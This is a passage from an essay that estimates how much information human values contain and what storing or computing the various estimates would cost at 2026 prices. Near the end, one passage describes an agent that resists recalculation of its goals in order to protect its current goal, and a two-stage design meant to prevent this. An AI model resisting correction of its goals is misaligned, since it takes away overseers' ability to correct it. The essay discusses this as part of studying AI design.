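| Simulated deliberation | What a person would decide after long reflection | 1 MB to 2 PB | Years of recording, or a brain scan | 1 MB to 2 PB | – | An AI that can predict the outcome |
| Trained language model | How people judge a chatbot's answers | 36 KB to 5 MB, given the model | 290,000 to 40 million verdicts | 8 GB | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain | The concepts in 144 TB of text |

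The shortest descriptions, 5,000 bits and 36 kilobytes, also rely most on the decoder, which must already have the features or the language model.

Some of the missing figures are easy to calculate. If a demonstration has 100 steps and records 1,000 features at one byte each, it takes up 100 kilobytes, so the lowest estimate comes to 1.9 gigabytes and the highest to 2.1 petabytes. The words in Dearnaley's larger library come to about 7.5 billion tokens, and running them through the imaginary 8-billion-parameter model would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The computation needed for a model of every person is harder to estimate, because Hibbard lets the designers choose how long the observing agent watches people and how much computing power it gets.

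### What they would cost in 2026

Most of the older dollar figures now look too low. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (2026) reports that the price of a 30-terabyte hard drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, or from about $17 to $41 per terabyte. The prices come from an index by VDURA, which sells storage systems. Individual buyers could pay less. BGR's *Are Hard Drives Still Worth Buying In 2026?* (2026) found a 32-terabyte drive for $760 in the spring, or $24 per terabyte.

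Renting chips has also become more expensive. According to iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. Buyers without a long contract may pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its rate to $4.50 on October 1. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 in October, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions.

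The next table uses $40 per terabyte and $3 per chip-hour. As before, each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

| Estimate | Disks | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Less than $1 | About $10^36 to simulate one person |
| Library | At most $40 | About $250 to read the larger version |
| Model of every person | $40 million to $32 trillion | – |
| Filmed lives | $3.1 million | $11 million to $115 million |
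| Demonstrations | At most $84,000 | – |
| Brain emulation | $96 billion for uncompressed images | $530 million per simulated year |
| Simulated deliberation | At most $80,000 | – |
| Trained language model | $5,800 for the training text | $3.6 million to pretrain |

The emulation figure is higher than its FLOP count would suggest, because the 20,000 chips are there mainly for their memory.

The film budget is the most out of date because disk prices have risen. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* budgeted $770,000 for disks at the 2024 price of $10 per terabyte. The same disks would now cost four times as much, which raises the whole budget from $1.37 million to about $3.7 million. Training might also need faster storage than plain hard drives. VDURA prices a 25-petabyte system that combines hard drives with flash memory at $12.86 million. At that rate, storage for the film would cost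 about $40 million.

AI Impacts' price of $30 per terabyte has lasted much better, but only because the long fall in disk prices stopped. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) found that prices had fallen tenfold about every 4.6 years, though they had hardly moved since 2011. If the trend had continued from 2015, a terabyte would now cost about 12 cents, and storing the contents of eight billion brains would cost at most $100 billion instead of $32 trillion. Nobody could buy that much storage anyway, because it would take 27 billion 30-terabyte drives, and Seagate and Western Digital have already sold nearly all their large drives through 2027.

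Chips have improved more steadily. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and noted that this amount had historically grown tenfold every five to ten years. At that rate, it would grow four- to sixteenfold by 2026. The actual increase is about fivefold, or about sevenfold at January's rental price.

An older figure for the whole brain is harder to compare. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that hardware to match the brain's computation would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Chips that run at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second now cost about $7.50 an hour. Much of the difference arises because AI Impacts measured how fast a computer can move information around, while Carlsmith counted arithmetic. The detailed emulation, which also depends heavily on memory, would cost about $60,000 an hour at current prices, well within the 2015 range.

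### Changing one assumption at a time

To see which assumptions matter most, we can change one at a time and keep the others fixed. Each change in this table replaces an assumption with one that gives a higher estimate.

| Rank | Assumption | Change | What grows | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of people | From one to eight billion, with nothing shared | Storage | 9.9 |
| 2 | What the decoder already knows | From a trained language model to none | Data | 9.6 |
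| 3 | Level of brain detail | From 10^13 to 10^22 FLOP per second | Computation | 9 |
| 4 | Perception and language | From transcripts to film | Data | 5.6 |
| 5 | Error tolerated | From 10% to 0.1% of the largest possible total | Demonstrations | 4 |
| 6 | Time horizon | From 10 steps to 100 | Demonstrations | 2 |

The top three factors are so close that their order depends on how far we vary each one. If an emulation had to include every atom in the body, brain detail would add nearly 32 powers of ten and easily rank first.

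The number of people matters much less if they have a lot in common. The exabyte estimate shrinks by a factor of 100 if they share 99% of what they remember, and by a factor of 100,000 if a kilobyte is enough for each person's differences. But a description of human values still has to include one person's values in full, so it can't be smaller than that.

For the decoder, the table compares 36 kilobytes of verdicts with the 144 terabytes of text needed to train the language model from scratch. The effect on description length is smaller, since adding the 8-gigabyte model to the message makes it about 220,000 times longer, or 5.3 powers of ten. A decoder that already has a reference genome saves only 1.6 powers of ten on one person's DNA, so a language model is unusually valuable to a decoder.

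The level of brain detail assumed also affects storage estimates. Landauer's 125 megabytes and AI Impacts' 100 terabytes are 5.9 powers of ten apart. The effect on training data could be even greater. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* starts from Carlsmith's range and calculates that a network would need between 10^12 and 10^26 examples to match whatever a brain can do in one second. Carlsmith's range accounts for at most four of the fourteen powers of ten between those figures. Much of the rest depends on the task, because a learner that gets frequent, detailed feedback needs far fewer examples than one that gets occasional, vague feedback.

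The essay treats these figures as upper bounds and warns that its scaling laws were out of date by 2022. It still concludes that people could label only a tiny fraction of so much data, and that seems right. At the low end of the range, the 40 million verdicts in the largest collection would be one example in 25,000.

Tolerating less error increases the number of demonstrations needed far more than it increases the length of the description. Learning each weight ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, but writing it down at that precision takes only 3.3 extra bits. The description of a thousand weights therefore grows from 5,000 bits to about 8,300.

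The effects of error and time horizon can't be added together, because the horizon makes no difference when the permitted error is a fixed percentage of the largest possible total.

With a longer horizon, more of the library would have to be right from the start if nobody could correct the AI later. In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Dearnaley points out that whether a fact is vital depends on whether the AI has to manage for months, years or centuries, because unlikely situations eventually come up. A danger with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century. For the simulated deliberation, by contrast, the horizon is how long the person thinks, and going from a year to a million years multiplies the computation needed for an exact calculation by a million.

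I would rank the decoder's knowledge as the most important factor in how many bits human values contain, because it changes what still has to be described. The number of people and the level of brain detail can also change the total enormously, but they mostly determine how many copies to make and how faithful those copies are.

### How much perception and language AI has solved

Several of the estimates assume that an AI can understand what it reads, hears and sees. Without that understanding, an AI can fail even if nothing is wrong with its goals. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that shoots itself while trying to dry its hair because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

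The assumption is safest for text. Language models can judge ordinary moral situations much as people do, and in Park and colleagues' study they inferred facts about participants that were not in their interviews. This supports Dearnaley's decision to leave language out of the library and his hope of replacing most of the books with a list of titles. If the list works, it reduces his estimate by a factor of about 10,000.

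Speech recognition is also good enough for most purposes. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, made fewer errors than human transcribers on a standard test of clear recorded speech. But a 2024 study found that about 1% of its transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and more than a third of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Newer systems may invent text less often. Occasional invented sentences wouldn't matter much in a five-year transcript, but they could in a two-hour interview, especially if a model inferred somebody's values from a single remark.

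Models have quickly become better at understanding video. EgoSchema, a test published in 2023, asks multiple-choice questions about three-minute clips filmed from the wearer's point of view. People got about 76% right, while the best models of the time got less than 33%. By late 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL had reached 77.9%. Following somebody's friendships over five years is still much harder than answering questions about a three-minute clip.

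*Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025) reports a small test closer to the lifelogging proposal. The author wore a camera headset for about a week and used the footage to fine-tune two versions of GPT-4o on a budget of $100. The larger model correctly identified the author as a doctoral student with a pet cat, but both models invented names for people in the footage. At $100 per week of footage, processing five years from a thousand volunteers would cost about $26 million. That is within the range for training the video model, though fine-tuning an existing model is much easier.

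These results make transcripts and written descriptions a realistic substitute for much of the film, so the lifelogging project could probably cut its data by several powers of ten. They also make Hibbard's surrogate agents plausible, since ordinary chatbots can already hold the conversations he had in mind.

Better perception also changes the estimates for demonstrations, though less obviously. A model that can interpret film could supply rough versions of the features that *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* assumes, such as a rating of how respectfully a nurse treats a patient. However, we would then have to check the model's concept of respect instead of defining respect ourselves. Better perception barely changes the genome estimate or the size of a brain scan.

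### What better measurement could settle

Researchers could reduce some of the uncertainty by experiment. If they had an accurate emulation of a fly, they could simplify it step by step and see when its behaviour changed, which would give a first idea of how much detail a brain model needs. To find out how much people share, they could train a model on interviews with a hundred thousand people and use it to predict the answers of one more person. The number of bits needed to correct its predictions would be a direct estimate of how much information is particular to that person.

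Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. Hibbard's book includes a drawing of a man who holds a syringe and imagines his life as an addict. The man cares about his health, family, friends and work, and knows he would neglect them all if he took the drug. His addicted self might rate that life differently. A perfect scan could predict both ratings, but somebody would still have to decide which one an AI should follow. Hibbard chooses the present self's rating. Christiano's design would follow whatever the man concluded after long reflection, which might differ from both ratings.

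How much error to permit is partly a question of fact and partly a choice. Experiments can show how often a particular mistake hurts people, but not how much risk people should accept in return for an earlier cure for cancer. Dearnaley's low estimate depends on his choice to begin with roughly the standard of care in a zoo. Someone who wanted an AI to settle hard moral questions could agree with him on all the facts and still ask for a library a thousand times larger.

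People can even disagree about whether a brain sets an upper limit on how much information a person's values contain. Someone might want an AI to handle cases they have never thought about, and might count the right answers to those cases as part of their values. On that view, a perfect copy of their brain would contain only the starting point for working out their values.

Much of the spread in the published figures comes from such choices. The smallest library takes up 100 megabytes, and the largest estimate for storing everyone's brain is 800 zettabytes, nearly 16 powers of ten more. Almost ten of those come from storing eight billion people instead of writing one general account. The remaining six come from the difference between a set of textbooks and the full capacity of a brain. Measuring how much of that capacity people use could reduce the six, but it couldn't settle whether someone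 needs the textbooks or the contents of a brain.

### What cheaper hardware would change

If disks and chips became a thousand times cheaper, the disks for one brain's images would cost $96 million, a year of emulation about $500,000, and training on the film at most $115,000, while the genome simulation would still cost $10^33. Prices would take about 14 years to fall that far if disk prices returned to their old trend and chips kept pace.

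Cameras and microscopes might become cheaper too, but not the hours that eight billion people would spend talking to Hibbard's surrogates.

Cheaper computing would also allow more accurate models of people. Hibbard wants an AI to recalculate its goals as its model improves, since a goal based on a rough model is also rough. But an agent maximising its current goal may have a reason to prevent the recalculation, because its later self would pursue something slightly different. His two-stage design is meant to avoid this conflict by letting the designers use the extra computing power before any agent has a goal to protect.

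None of this would tell a learner which parts of a person's behaviour express their values. More observation and computing are enough to uncover some hidden facts. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent sees two on-off signals that repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two signals have only four combinations, so something the agent can't see must track the position in the sequence. The shortest explanation uses three hidden variables, and a program that tried every set of rules of that length found only one that produced the sequence. A faster computer could run the same kind of search on a much larger world.

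The search works because every wrong set of rules eventually predicts a step that the agent doesn't observe. But Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a wrong account of what somebody wants may make no wrong predictions, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the error.
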